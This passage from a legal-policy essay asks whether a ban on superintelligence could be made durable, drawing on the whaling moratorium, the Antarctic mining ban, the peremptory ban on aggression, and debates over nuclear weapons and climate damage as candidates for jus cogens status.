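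The commission's scientists did the work the paragraph required. By 1992 they had a method for calculating safe catches, which was so cautious that one leading expert thought almost every fishery in the world would have to close if the same method were applied to them. When the commission did not adopt it in 1993, Philip Hammond, the British chairman of the scientific committee, resigned in protest. Members accepted the method in 1994 but wanted to agree on monitoring and enforcement before using it. Talks on those rules broke down in 2005. Opponents of whaling said the whaling countries had refused international observers and would not pay for enforcement, while Morishita says the opponents added a new condition whenever the whaling countries accepted the last one.

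Under a conditional prohibition of superintelligence, governments that opposed the technology for other reasons could likewise dispute the inspections indefinitely, even if scientists unanimously reported that they had met the technical condition.

In 2006 pro-whaling countries won a 33 to 32 vote to declare the moratorium no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal force, and changing the catch limits would have taken three quarters of the votes, or 49 of the 65. A 2010 compromise that would have permitted some whaling for ten years in return for smaller catches also failed. At the commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda and its co-sponsors proposed reopening commercial whaling but withdrew the resolution on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). The three-quarters threshold also makes it harder to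 add protections. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of it at the same meeting, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

### States that escaped the moratorium

The countries that most disliked the whaling moratorium could opt out of it, which made it easier for the others to keep. Under the whaling convention, a member that objects to a change in the annex within a set period is not bound by it. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* records that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to paragraph 10(e), which contains the moratorium. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew its objection in stages during 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its fishing rights, and then hunted under permits for scientific research. Norway kept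 its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in 1982, so it was bound by it. It left the commission in 1992 and later applied to rejoin with a reservation to the moratorium. Members voted 25 to 20 in May 2002 to uphold an earlier refusal, according to Just Food, but Iceland rejoined later that year with the reservation. Some governments rejected its claim to membership for years afterwards. Leaving and rejoining gave Iceland an exemption it could no longer get by objecting. A country could not do this under the Madrid Protocol, which forbids reservations.

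Japan, which had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling, left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its departure did not lead many other members to leave, and the commission still has 89 members.

*End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, counts more than 44,000 whales that Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed through these routes since 1986, or roughly 1,200 a year. Commercial whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, or some 29,000 a year, according to commission figures reported by Statista. A whaling ban can therefore achieve most of its purpose with three countries exempt, but a superintelligence ban could not.

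Both sides could also try to change the balance of votes by recruiting new members, since any state can join the commission by notifying the American government. The commission had 14 members in 1972, when it declined to adopt a moratorium, and 37 took part in the vote ten years later. Environmental groups now accuse Japan of having built a bloc of African and Caribbean states that votes in its interest. The Madrid Protocol prevents this by giving the decisive votes to a fixed list of countries. But the list reflects who was doing research in Antarctica in 1991, and South Africa is the only African country on it. A similar list in an AI treaty would give a lasting veto to today's leading states and none to a country that became important later.

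High thresholds also raise the problem Jefferson saw in relying on repeal, which may be legal but out of reach in practice. In 2006 a narrow majority of the commission's voting members wanted to end the moratorium but had no prospect of doing so. Mill's fixed terms would have forced a new decision. Governments that know this history may also distrust, with some reason, any proposal for a "temporary" halt to AI that has no end date.

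### Bans on things that few states badly want

Nobody was mining Antarctica in 1991. Ice covers about 98 percent of the continent, and no company had shown that it could extract anything there at a profit, so governments gave up only a distant possibility. Every country active in Antarctica has since joined the Protocol, which means it hardly matters that the ban does not bind countries that haven't joined.

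The whaling countries did have an industry to lose, but demand for whale meat has collapsed. Japan consumed around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s and now consumes about 5,000, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026) reports that Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025 partly because they would not have been profitable enough. Iceland resumed whaling in 2026, but its government has announced a bill for spring 2027 that could end commercial whaling permanently. If Iceland stops, the moratorium's voting rule will have played little part in that decision.

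So the evidence that a high threshold can make a ban last comes from two activities that few countries are eager to pursue. Countries that cared enough about whaling objected, made a reservation or left. The mining ban has never faced such pressure, but it would if the price of some Antarctic mineral rose far enough. The exception for research has already raised suspicions. In 2024 a British expert told a parliamentary committee that Russian seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea might be prospecting for oil, while Russia maintained that they were scientific. An exception for AI safety research would cause similar disputes, and inspectors would find it harder to distinguish safety research from banned development, because the same training run can serve both purposes.

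The Antarctic case does support banning an activity before companies have invested in it, but with superintelligence they already have.

Article 25 also keeps the mining ban in place until a binding regime for mining is in force. A superintelligence treaty could copy this rule, whatever majority its drafters choose for amendments, so that the ban doesn't lapse with nothing to replace it.

The exit clause would be harder to copy. At least five years must pass after a vote to allow mining before any country can lawfully leave, and that country would then need several more years to open a mine under the ice. This would give the other parties plenty of time to still ratify the new regime. A country leaving a superintelligence ban might need only months to build the technology, and a government that feared a rival's project would be unlikely to wait for 20 others to vote for the change it wanted.

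## The ban on aggression: how a treaty rule became a peremptory norm

The ban on aggression binds every state, whatever treaties it has signed. A government could escape the whaling moratorium by objecting to it or leaving the commission, but it cannot escape this ban in either way. The ban is a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*, or "compelling law"), a rule that states cannot set aside even by agreement among themselves. It began in 1928 as an ordinary treaty promise, so its history shows how a rule can become peremptory and how long that may take.

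The Vienna Convention of 1969 was the first treaty to recognize peremptory norms. Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void and ends if a conflicting peremptory norm emerges later. The Convention gives no examples of these norms and no procedure for identifying them. The fullest official guidance is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with a commentary.

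### The two-part test

To be peremptory, a rule must first belong to general international law, which applies equally to every state. Such rules are usually custom. The International Law Commission accepts that a treaty provision could also serve as a basis, but found little practice to support this. In a 2001 case, a prisoner on death row in the United States argued that a peremptory norm forbade his execution. The appeals court answered that only 61 countries, about 32 percent, had completely abolished the death penalty. Abolition was therefore not even custom, so it could not be a peremptory norm.

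States must also accept that the rule allows no derogation, meaning that no group of them may set it aside by agreement, and that only a later peremptory rule can modify it. Custom reserves the fish near a country's coast to that country, for example, but two neighbours may agree to open their waters to each other, so the rule is law without being peremptory. Anyone who claims that a rule is peremptory must produce evidence that states accept it as such, not merely that it is important.

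The acceptance must come from "a very large and representative majority of States". The Commission set no number and did not require unanimity, so a few governments cannot prevent a norm from emerging. It did want support from different regions, legal systems and cultures. The views of campaign groups and international organizations may provide context but do not count as acceptance, although Canada had suggested including them.

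Evidence that a rule is peremptory can come from official statements, diplomatic letters, constitutions, laws, national court decisions, treaties and resolutions. When the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that the ban on torture was peremptory, it cited several treaties, a General Assembly resolution, the domestic law of almost all states and the regular denunciation of torture in public forums. The evidence as a whole must show that states reject any derogation from the rule, so its repetition in many treaties is not enough.

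An annex to the conclusions lists eight peremptory norms. Six are prohibitions, covering aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid. The others are the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. The list is not exhaustive. The International Law Commission collected norms that it had called peremptory in earlier work, and admitted that it had not applied its own test to them. Dire Tladi, a South African lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, led the project. His *Second report on jus cogens* (Tladi 2017) recorded that members were evenly split on whether to include a list at all.

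### What the rank changes

A peremptory norm overrides every other kind of international commitment.

| Conflicting commitment | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| A treaty concluded after the norm emerged | Void from the start, in whole |
| A treaty concluded before the norm emerged | Ends when the norm emerges, though separable provisions may survive |
| A reservation to a treaty | Does not release the state from the norm |
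| Ordinary custom | Never forms, or ceases to exist as far as it conflicts |
| A state's unilateral promise | Creates no obligation, or loses its force if the norm emerges later |
| A decision of an international organization | Creates no obligation as far as it conflicts |

In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland. A similar agreement today would be void, including any harmless provisions, and the parties would have to undo its effects as far as possible.

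Persistent objectors lose their exemption from a customary rule if the rule becomes peremptory. De Wet (2019), in *Entrenching international values through positive law*, notes that South Africa claimed to be a persistent objector to the ban on racial discrimination and apartheid, and that other states universally rejected the claim.

States owe peremptory duties to the international community as a whole, so lawyers call them obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"). Any state, even one not directly harmed, may therefore hold a violator responsible. If a breach is gross or systematic, all states must cooperate by lawful means to end it. They must not recognize the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. After a conquest, for instance, every other government must keep treating the seized territory as part of the state that lost it. The violator cannot rely on the usual excuses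 for breaking international law, such as necessity.

Some duties owed to all states are not peremptory. According to the International Law Commission, the duty to protect the environment of the high seas may be one of them. Drafters of a ban on superintelligence could therefore try to give every party the right to complain of a breach, even if the ban is not a peremptory norm.

### How governments responded

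The Commission asked the General Assembly to take note of the conclusions, annex them to a resolution and commend them to states. It did not propose a treaty, so the conclusions have only as much force as governments and courts choose to give them.

Governments had commented throughout the drafting and agreed on much of it. They were virtually unanimous that a peremptory norm must apply worldwide, which rules out regional versions. Many, including Chile, Iran, Mexico and South Africa, also said that such a norm binds even persistent objectors.

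Great powers objected most to the conclusions' rule on the United Nations Security Council, under which a Council decision is not binding if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. Britain replied that no state practice supported a right to refuse a binding resolution on this ground. Russia warned that the text could undermine the Council, and the United States had earlier cautioned against general statements on the subject. All three are permanent members with a veto. The Commission kept the rule but called such a conflict highly unlikely and advised states to interpret Council decisions as consistent with peremptory norms wherever possible.

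### From the Kellogg–Briand Pact to the Charter

International law once allowed states to use war as an instrument of policy. In 1927 the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, proposed that France and the United States promise never to fight each other. The American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, did not want anything resembling an alliance with France, so he suggested inviting other countries to join. Fifteen states signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact in Paris on 27 August 1928, and by 1939 it bound 63.

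The parties to the Kellogg-Briand Pact renounced war as an instrument of national policy and agreed to settle their disputes peacefully. The Pact had no end date and no exit clause, but it had no court, no inspectors and no definition of war. Kellogg assured other governments that each nation alone could decide whether it needed to fight in self-defence. The supreme-interests clauses of later arms treaties similarly let each state judge whether its own reasons for withdrawing are sufficient.

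Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and avoided calling the campaign a war. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. None of them withdrew from the Pact first. The United States refused to recognize the puppet state Japan set up in Manchuria. That was a policy decision at the time, but states now have a legal duty to refuse recognition in such cases.

The Pact had its greatest legal effect after it had failed. At the Nuremberg trial of 1945–1946, lawyers for the German leaders argued that the Pact did not make aggressive war a crime or set a penalty for it. The tribunal answered that once states had renounced war as an instrument of policy, such a war was illegal, and those who planned and waged it were committing a crime. It also rejected the claim that Germany alone could judge whether it had acted in self-defence, because that would make the law unenforceable. It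 convicted twelve men of crimes against peace.

In a later trial at Nuremberg, an American military tribunal applied an early version of the idea behind Article 53. Executives of the Krupp steel company had used French prisoners of war in weapons factories. As de Wet recounts, the defence relied on an agreement between Germany and Vichy France but could not prove it existed. The tribunal held in 1948 that such an agreement would have been void even if it had existed, because it was plainly immoral.

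By then the United Nations Charter of 1945 had replaced the Pact's promise with a broader one. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state, so a government can no longer escape the rule by refusing to call its campaign a war. States may still use force in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorizes it.

### From the Charter to peremptory rank

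The Charter is a treaty, so its rule needed another basis to bind states regardless of membership. The International Law Commission, drawing on a 1969 judgment, says that a treaty may write down an existing custom, complete one that is still forming, or lead to later practice that becomes custom. Roberto Ago, an Italian member of the Commission, explained in 1966 that a peremptory rule owed its rank to having become general law, even if it first appeared in a treaty. A state that left the United Nations would therefore still have to obey the ban.

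Also in 1966, the Commission called the Charter's law on the use of force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule. In 1970 the International Court of Justice included the outlawing of aggression among the duties that states owe to the whole international community.

The Court returned to the ban in 1986, after Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours. The terms on which the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction prevented the judges from applying the Charter, so they applied customary law and held that it also contained the ban on force. They noted that states often called the ban a fundamental or cardinal principle, and quoted the Commission's statement of 1966. De Wet treats this as an implicit endorsement of the rule's peremptory status. The Court ruled against the United States, which had already ended its general acceptance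 of the Court's jurisdiction by giving notice but could not withdraw from the ban in the same way.

The Commission first identified the ban as peremptory 38 years after the Pact. The *Nicaragua* judgment came after 58 years and the 2022 list after 94. Part of the delay arose because no general treaty recognized peremptory norms until 1969, so a new norm might advance faster today.

In *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law*, Tladi links the peremptory status of the ban on aggression to the atrocities of the Second World War, and that of the ban on racial discrimination to apartheid. In both cases the harm came first, whereas supporters of a superintelligence ban want governments to act before any comparable disaster. They would therefore need another source of agreement.

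In 1966 the Commission referred to the use of force in general, but its later list names only aggression, a more serious form of unlawful force such as an invasion or a blockade. A small border clash might therefore break the Charter without breaching the peremptory norm, although the Commission did not try to define the norm's limits.

### Breaking the rule without ending it

States have broken the rule many times. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Afghanistan in 1979, Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many lawyers also count the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. No total is agreed, because governments usually claim that an exception covers them, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any finding by the Council against itself.

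The *Nicaragua* judgment explains how a custom can survive such conduct. The Court did not require perfect compliance. It reasoned that when a state breaks a rule but justifies itself by appealing to an exception, the justification confirms that the state accepts the rule. Russia told the United Nations in 2022 that it was acting in self-defence. The General Assembly rejected this and deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, which reaffirmed the norm but did not stop the war.

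A ban on superintelligence could not depend on this kind of resilience. States can reaffirm the ban on aggression after each war and occasionally reverse a conquest, as a coalition did in Kuwait in 1991. But if one violation of a superintelligence ban produced a system nobody could control, it would hardly matter that the ban was still legally binding.

### How a peremptory norm can change

Under Article 53, a later norm of the same rank can modify a peremptory norm. Older writers, by contrast, based peremptory norms on natural law and regarded them as unchangeable. No state can withdraw from the ban on aggression, and no group of states can exempt itself, but the international community as a whole could still change the ban.

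Changing a peremptory norm lawfully would be hard. States often change ordinary custom by acting against it until others accept the new practice. But the International Law Commission concluded that a custom conflicting with a peremptory norm does not come into existence. A treaty permitting what the norm forbids is void. A very large and representative majority of states would have to accept the new rule as peremptory at the same moment it became general law.

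Some argue that a state may invade another to stop mass killing, even without the Security Council's approval. Under the ordinary rules, a few such interventions might begin a new custom if other governments welcomed them, but under a peremptory ban they would remain breaches until nearly all states accepted the exception as peremptory too. Supporters of the exception would presumably have to build that agreement through statements and resolutions before any state used it.

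Mahmoud Hmoud, a Jordanian member of the Commission, thought that custom could never modify a peremptory norm in practice. The Commission as a whole disagreed but did not explain how a modification would work. Tladi finds this unsurprising, because the question involves a fundamental tension in the law. Law needs stability to be legitimate, but it becomes irrelevant if it cannot respond to changes in technology, politics and morals.

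Tladi uses the ban on force as his example. Some lawyers argue that the ban now permits humanitarian intervention, or self-defence against armed groups operating from a state that did not direct their attacks. Tladi doubts that the law has changed in either way, even under the rules for ordinary international law, and he sees the ban's peremptory rank as a further obstacle. He thinks the high threshold for changing a peremptory norm partly explains why the ban remains unchanged despite this pressure. He welcomes that result for self-defence but acknowledges that the same threshold can obstruct progress.

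De Wet is less confident that peremptory rank protects the rule. Lawyers and governments have disputed the limits of self-defence ever since the *Nicaragua* judgment, and every broader reading of that exception narrows the ban. Both arguments are persuasive, because the rank makes it difficult to add an exception openly but does less to stop governments from stretching an existing one. The drafters of any lasting ban would have to define its exceptions as carefully as its duration.

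In one respect, a peremptory norm is easier to change than a treaty without an exit clause, because a few objecting states cannot block the change, and the new version would bind them too. But there is no conference, vote or scheduled review for changing it. Unlike a government that wants to lift the Antarctic mining ban, one that wants to change a peremptory norm does not know which states it must persuade.

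The Convention also does not cover the case where a peremptory norm loses support and no new norm replaces it. A norm's peremptory rank depends on states accepting it, so a norm that most states had stopped accepting would presumably lose that rank. But Article 53 allows a peremptory norm to be changed only by another peremptory norm, and a general loss of acceptance would be hard to distinguish from widespread breach.

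### Doubts about effect and about who decides

De Wet argues that peremptory rank has had little practical effect. In 1964 Cyprus claimed that a treaty was contrary to a peremptory norm if it gave Turkey a right to intervene by force, as Turkey said it did. Some Arab states made a similar objection to the Camp David Accords of 1978, arguing that the accords denied Palestinians self-determination. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States argued that the Soviet-Afghan friendship treaty would be void if it endorsed the intervention. None of these claims affected a treaty's validity.

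Courts have been cautious too. In 2006 the International Court of Justice refused to hear a case without the consent of the states involved, even though the case concerned a peremptory norm. In 2012 it upheld Germany's immunity from lawsuits in Italian courts over war crimes. De Wet concludes that peremptory status mainly strengthens a moral appeal and puts a heavier burden of argument on the other side. She adds that giving a few norms a special rank may make other obligations seem less important.

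The record on treaties is ambiguous, however. Governments seldom put a plan for aggression into a treaty, perhaps partly because they know such a treaty would be void, though nobody can measure that effect. The immunity judgment is also narrow. The Court found no conflict between a ban on atrocities and a rule about which courts may hear a claim. If Tladi is right that peremptory rank has helped to keep new exceptions out of the ban on force, a search for voided treaties would miss that effect.

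Critics also fear that those who identify these norms, whether powerful states, judges or scholars, could present their own preferences as higher law. De Wet sees some support for this worry in the Western liberal origins of most of the norms that writers cite. But the category was not simply a Western imposition. She also reports that socialist and newly independent states backed Article 53 in Vienna, while some Western governments, notably France, were reluctant.

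The 2022 conclusions address part of the criticism by requiring support across regions and cultures. But the Commission did not apply that test to its own list, which makes the conclusions less convincing. Tladi himself thinks that some norms have this rank for historical reasons, while more deserving ones, such as the ban on sex discrimination, go unrecognized.

Courts also cannot hear every dispute about a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission recommends that a state challenging a treaty or another rule for conflicting with such a norm follow the steps in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, including the three-month wait for objections. If the states cannot settle the dispute within a further twelve months and an objecting state offers to go to court, the challenger should wait for the ruling. This procedure is voluntary. The Convention gives the International Court of Justice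 jurisdiction over such disputes about treaties, but neither the United States nor China has accepted that jurisdiction. If either denied that a norm was peremptory, there might be no court with the power to decide.

### Leaving ordinary custom

Most customary rules are not peremptory, but on the prevailing view states cannot withdraw from them either. Bradley and Gulati thought it odd that a state can often leave a treaty it expressly agreed to, but not a custom it may never have approved. Earlier writers such as Vattel had accepted that a nation could announce that it would no longer follow certain customs. A right to withdraw might let outdated rules change without a state having to break them first. Bradley and Gulati did not propose extending that right to peremptory norms.

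The comparison with treaties is weaker than it looks. States can usually leave a treaty because the parties wrote an exit clause, and Article 56 presumes against withdrawal when they did not. Custom has no such clause. The older authorities also give only partial support. Vattel's remark concerned one branch of the law of nations, and he thought other branches bound every nation, whether or not it wanted to be bound.

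The International Court of Justice also said in 1969 that states may sometimes exclude parts of a treaty through reservations, but that customary rules "must have equal force for all members of the international community". The Court was stating the prevailing view more than defending it. Tladi cites a practical defence by the scholars Guzman and Hsiang. If law rested purely on consent, states could agree on a rule only when it benefited every affected state, whereas custom lets a large majority establish a rule for everyone. A general right to withdraw would give a veto back to the states that most need to be restrained.

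That argument is strongest for rules against conduct that harms outsiders and weaker for rules that mainly divide benefits, such as fishing rights. The old limits on coastal fishing zones changed partly because countries such as Iceland claimed wider zones than other states thought the law allowed, and enough governments later did the same. A right to withdraw might have made that change more orderly. If a ban on superintelligence became ordinary customary law, a dissatisfied state could likewise challenge it by building a superintelligent system and hoping others would accept the result.

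## Nuclear weapons, climate damage and superintelligence as candidates for peremptory rank

Supporters of bans on nuclear weapons and on irreversible environmental damage have claimed peremptory rank for them, though neither has the decades of agreed practice behind the ban on aggression. Both resemble a superintelligence ban because the harm they are meant to prevent could reach the whole world and might be impossible to undo.

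### What the Court decided about nuclear weapons in 1996

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The Court answered in July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which carries weight but is not binding. The judges found, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaties nor custom contained a comprehensive and universal ban on using the weapons.

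Some states had argued that a customary ban already existed because nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945. Nuclear powers replied that they had held back only because the circumstances that might justify use had not arisen, and that they still relied on deterrence. The Court thought states were too deeply divided for fifty years of non-use to prove a legal duty.

The judges then applied the general law of war, which forbids attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. They split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the outcome. The Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether this applied in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

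Some states had also argued that the relevant rules of war were peremptory. The Court declined to rule on this because the General Assembly had asked whether nuclear weapons were lawful, and the judges could answer by deciding whether the rules applied, without deciding their rank. The question therefore stayed open until the International Law Commission included the basic rules of humanitarian law in its 2022 list of peremptory norms. If the list is right, a peremptory norm now governs nuclear attacks, but it applies in the same way to attacks with every other weapon, according to what they do to civilians.

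### Banning a use and banning an object

*The Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Light of the Prohibition of Genocide* (Swazo and Islam, 2024) argues that nearly any nuclear attack would kill civilians indiscriminately. It allows a possible exception for a small weapon fired at an army in a desert or at warships far out at sea. Unlike a ban on indiscriminate attacks, a ban on the weapon itself would cover those cases.

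Bans on objects are easier to verify than bans on conduct, because inspectors don't have to wait to see how the owner behaves. But they also forbid harmless ownership, so they need broader agreement. None of the eight norms on the Commission's list is a ban on an object. The list omits even the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which nearly every state has accepted by treaty.

A ban on possessing nuclear weapons is an even weaker candidate. Almost every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which accepts that five countries have them. It is hard to argue that the same states believe no country may ever have them.

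A superintelligence ban would have to prohibit the system itself, because a rule against misuse would come too late if nobody could control the system.

### The nuclear ban treaty and the states that reject it

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. Article 1 forbids the parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons under any circumstances. In the preamble, the parties state that any use would be contrary to humanitarian law. They make no exception for extreme self-defence when a state's survival is at stake, the case the International Court of Justice could not rule on in 1996. The treaty does not describe the ban as peremptory.

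The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join the treaty and would reject any claim that it reflected customary law or contributed to its development. Russia and China joined them in repeating this position in October 2018. The five states argued that the treaty ignored the security conditions that made deterrence necessary, and that it might undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

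These statements have a legal purpose, because they could make the five states persistent objectors to any customary ban. They also make it harder for the ban to become peremptory, especially since many allies under American protection share the objections.

Swazo and Islam think the majority already exists. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and about 186 do not, and they argue that the 186 can bind the nine. But a country without nuclear weapons may still not accept that the law forbids them to everyone. Swazo and Islam concede that NATO members' position is complicated, but maintain that an overwhelming majority of states favour abolition. The treaty's membership does not yet support this claim, since its 75 parties are fewer than two fifths of the world's states.

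### Would a nuclear attack be genocide?

Lawyers can argue that using nuclear weapons breaches the existing ban on genocide, rather than wait for a new norm. Genocide means certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Swazo and Islam note that the international tribunal for Rwanda defined a national group by common citizenship, so the people of an enemy country would qualify. The International Court of Justice has also accepted that intent to destroy a group within a limited area can be enough. Swazo and Islam then argue that nuclear weapons are so destructive that launching one shows intent to destroy the people it is aimed at.

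The last step is the weakest. Swazo and Islam acknowledge that it would be hard to prove that American leaders bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki to destroy the Japanese as a group. Governments usually attack to win or end a war. The International Court of Justice considered the genocide argument in 1996 and held that whether using nuclear weapons is genocide would depend on the circumstances of each case.

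They do not think merely possessing nuclear weapons is genocide, though they see a stronger case when a state aims them at an enemy's cities. Security Council practice also gives their argument little support. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council called the proliferation of nuclear weapons a threat to peace, but they admit that this wording does not cover the arsenals of existing nuclear powers.

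To condemn possession itself, they turn to natural law, the idea that any valid law must respect certain basic human values. They concede that this may sound far-fetched and departs from how most international lawyers now work. They also suggest that the General Assembly ask the Court for a new opinion on possession, since the 1996 question covered only threat and use. The Court might avoid the subject. In 2016 it dismissed the Marshall Islands' disarmament case against Britain, again on the president's casting vote, because it found no legal dispute between the two countries.

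### The Inter-American Court on irreversible environmental damage

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, was much bolder in its advisory opinion of 29 May 2025. Chile and Colombia had asked what duties states have in the climate emergency. The court held that a peremptory norm forbids human conduct that may irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystems on which life depends. The judges split four to three on this point, according to *When climate reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Cardoso Campos, 2025).

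According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' official summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the majority began with the scientific finding that irreversible damage is changing the conditions in which species can live, and described the risk as existential. Peremptory norms already protect some fundamental rights, which people can enjoy only on a habitable planet. The majority reasoned that international law would undermine those protections if it did not also categorically forbid destroying the planet's balance.

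To turn this into law, the majority relied on the principle of effectiveness, under which courts interpret rights and duties so that they achieve their purpose. It added that the ban was necessary, reflected universal values and was compatible with existing law. It concluded that all states must cooperate to end breaches of the norm.

Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025) lists the opinion's examples of such damage, which include the loss of primary forests that regulate the climate, the mass loss of species, long-lasting toxic pollution, and the disruption of the carbon and nitrogen cycles.

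Supporters of a superintelligence ban could use nearly the same argument. If an uncontrollable system might kill everyone, building it would also threaten the precondition of every other right. But the argument can justify too much. Peace and a food supply are preconditions of most rights too, and not every rule that protects them is peremptory. Someone who believed that only superintelligence could stop a deadly pandemic could use the same argument to claim a peremptory duty to build it.

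### The dissents and the criticism

The dissenters were the Court's president, Nancy Hernández López, and judges Patricia Pérez Goldberg and Humberto Sierra Porto. Pérez Goldberg pointed out that the Court's November 2023 judgment on pollution in the Peruvian city of La Oroya had called for the "progressive recognition" of such a ban as peremptory. De Armenteras Cabot (2025), in *¿La prohibición de dañar gravemente el ambiente como norma de ius cogens?*, describes this as a proposal to the world's states. Pérez Goldberg could not see how a norm that lacked sufficient consensus in 2023 had acquired it so soon afterwards.

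The voting record supports her. Three judges had already written in 2023 that the international community recognized the ban as peremptory. In 2025 all three voted for that view, and a fourth vote made it the Court's. This shows a change of opinion on a bench of seven judges, but the Commission's test requires acceptance by states.

Hernández López thought that states could owe the duty to prevent irreversible damage to the whole international community, but that the duty was not peremptory. Daniel Cerqueira, a human rights lawyer, agrees that the majority confused the two categories (Cerqueira, in *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)*). He also objects that existing peremptory norms forbid particular acts, such as torture, and do not extend to everything that might endanger the rights they protect. The Netherlands had made a similar point to the Commission, observing that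 the ban on torture protects some aspects of human dignity but not all of them.

Markus Gehring, a Cambridge law professor who wrote the Columbia Law School article, defends the result. He concedes that the Court did not follow the Commission's method, but argues that courts should interpret the requirement of acceptance by states more flexibly when human existence is at risk. He also cites states from several regions, including Vanuatu, Burkina Faso, Kiribati and Panama, that told the International Court of Justice that climate norms might be peremptory.

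Gehring shows that the idea has support beyond one region, but he names only about ten states, some of which merely raised the possibility, and he notes that several others opposed it. The size of a threat gives governments a good reason to accept a norm, but it is not evidence that they have accepted it. Although Cardoso Campos takes the interest of the 613 participants in the proceedings as a sign of wide social and academic consensus, the Commission counts only acceptance by states.

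The majority's use of a general principle is also open to dispute. The Commission accepts that general principles of law may serve as a basis for peremptory norms, but the United States told it that no state practice or international case law supported this. The United States, whose compliance would matter most, would raise the same objection to a superintelligence ban derived from the principle of effectiveness.

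Cerqueira gives an example of how such a ruling can lose support. In 2006 the Inter-American Court held that both the ban on crimes against humanity and the duty to investigate them were peremptory. No other international court has held that the duty is peremptory, and in recent judgments the Inter-American Court has again applied the label only to the ban.

### How far the International Court of Justice went

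In its own climate opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states have duties under customary law to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, including a duty to prevent significant harm across borders, and that they owe these duties to all states. Cerqueira reports that the court did not mention peremptory norms. As a result, any state can complain of a breach, but the duties do not override conflicting treaties, which is close to what Hernández López had proposed.

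The Court also affirmed a human right to a healthy environment, as de Armenteras Cabot notes. So in both 1996 and 2025 it strengthened the law on a global danger without giving that law peremptory rank. Advocates of a superintelligence ban should probably expect similar caution from it.

### Testing a ban on superintelligence

Peremptory rank would be very useful to a superintelligence ban because it would void even an agreement between two great powers to build such a system together. But the ban would currently fail both parts of the Commission's test for that rank.

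The ban would first have to be part of general international law, most likely as custom, but there is not yet a general practice to build on. No treaty in force bans superintelligence, and companies in the leading countries openly say they are trying to build it. The fact that no state has built it yet is even weaker evidence of a customary ban than the non-use of nuclear weapons was in 1996. The nuclear powers chose not to use weapons they had, whereas nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence.

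The United States and China would have particular influence at this stage. In a 1969 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a treaty rule can become custom quickly only if state practice is extensive and includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For superintelligence, those are the countries with the leading developers, so domestic bans in a hundred states that could not build it anyway would not be enough.

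A very large and representative majority of states would then have to accept the ban as peremptory. Agreeing that superintelligence is dangerous, or that a treaty against it is wise, would not be enough.

An exit clause in the treaty would not necessarily prevent the ban from becoming peremptory. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lets a party withdraw at the end of each five-year period, yet the ban on genocide is peremptory and still binds a state that leaves. A clause allowing the parties to license superintelligence by a vote would weaken the case for peremptory status more, because it would suggest that they thought they were free to lift the ban.

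A conditional prohibition could in principle be peremptory if the condition was part of the rule. The ban on the use of force, for example, does not apply to self-defence. States might similarly accept a rule against building superintelligence without proof of safety, and building a design proven safe would comply with it. But they would have to agree on what counts as proof, because the rule would restrain very little if each government could decide for itself.

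The rule would also have to be definite enough for governments to know when they were breaking it. The Commission does not list this criterion separately, but states can hardly accept a ban without knowing what it covers. Torture has had a treaty definition since 1984. "AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks" describes a finished system, and a useful ban would have to stop the work earlier, perhaps at a certain amount of computing power. Treaty bodies can set such limits and revise them as methods improve. Custom develops too slowly for that, and a peremptory norm would be even harder to change.

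One advantage of a superintelligence ban over the Inter-American Court's environmental norm is that other states could tell much more clearly who had broken the ban. Climate damage comes from the combined emissions of nearly every country over many decades, so it is difficult to say which act violates the norm. Building a superintelligent system would be a separate project with an identifiable owner.

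### Duties that already exist

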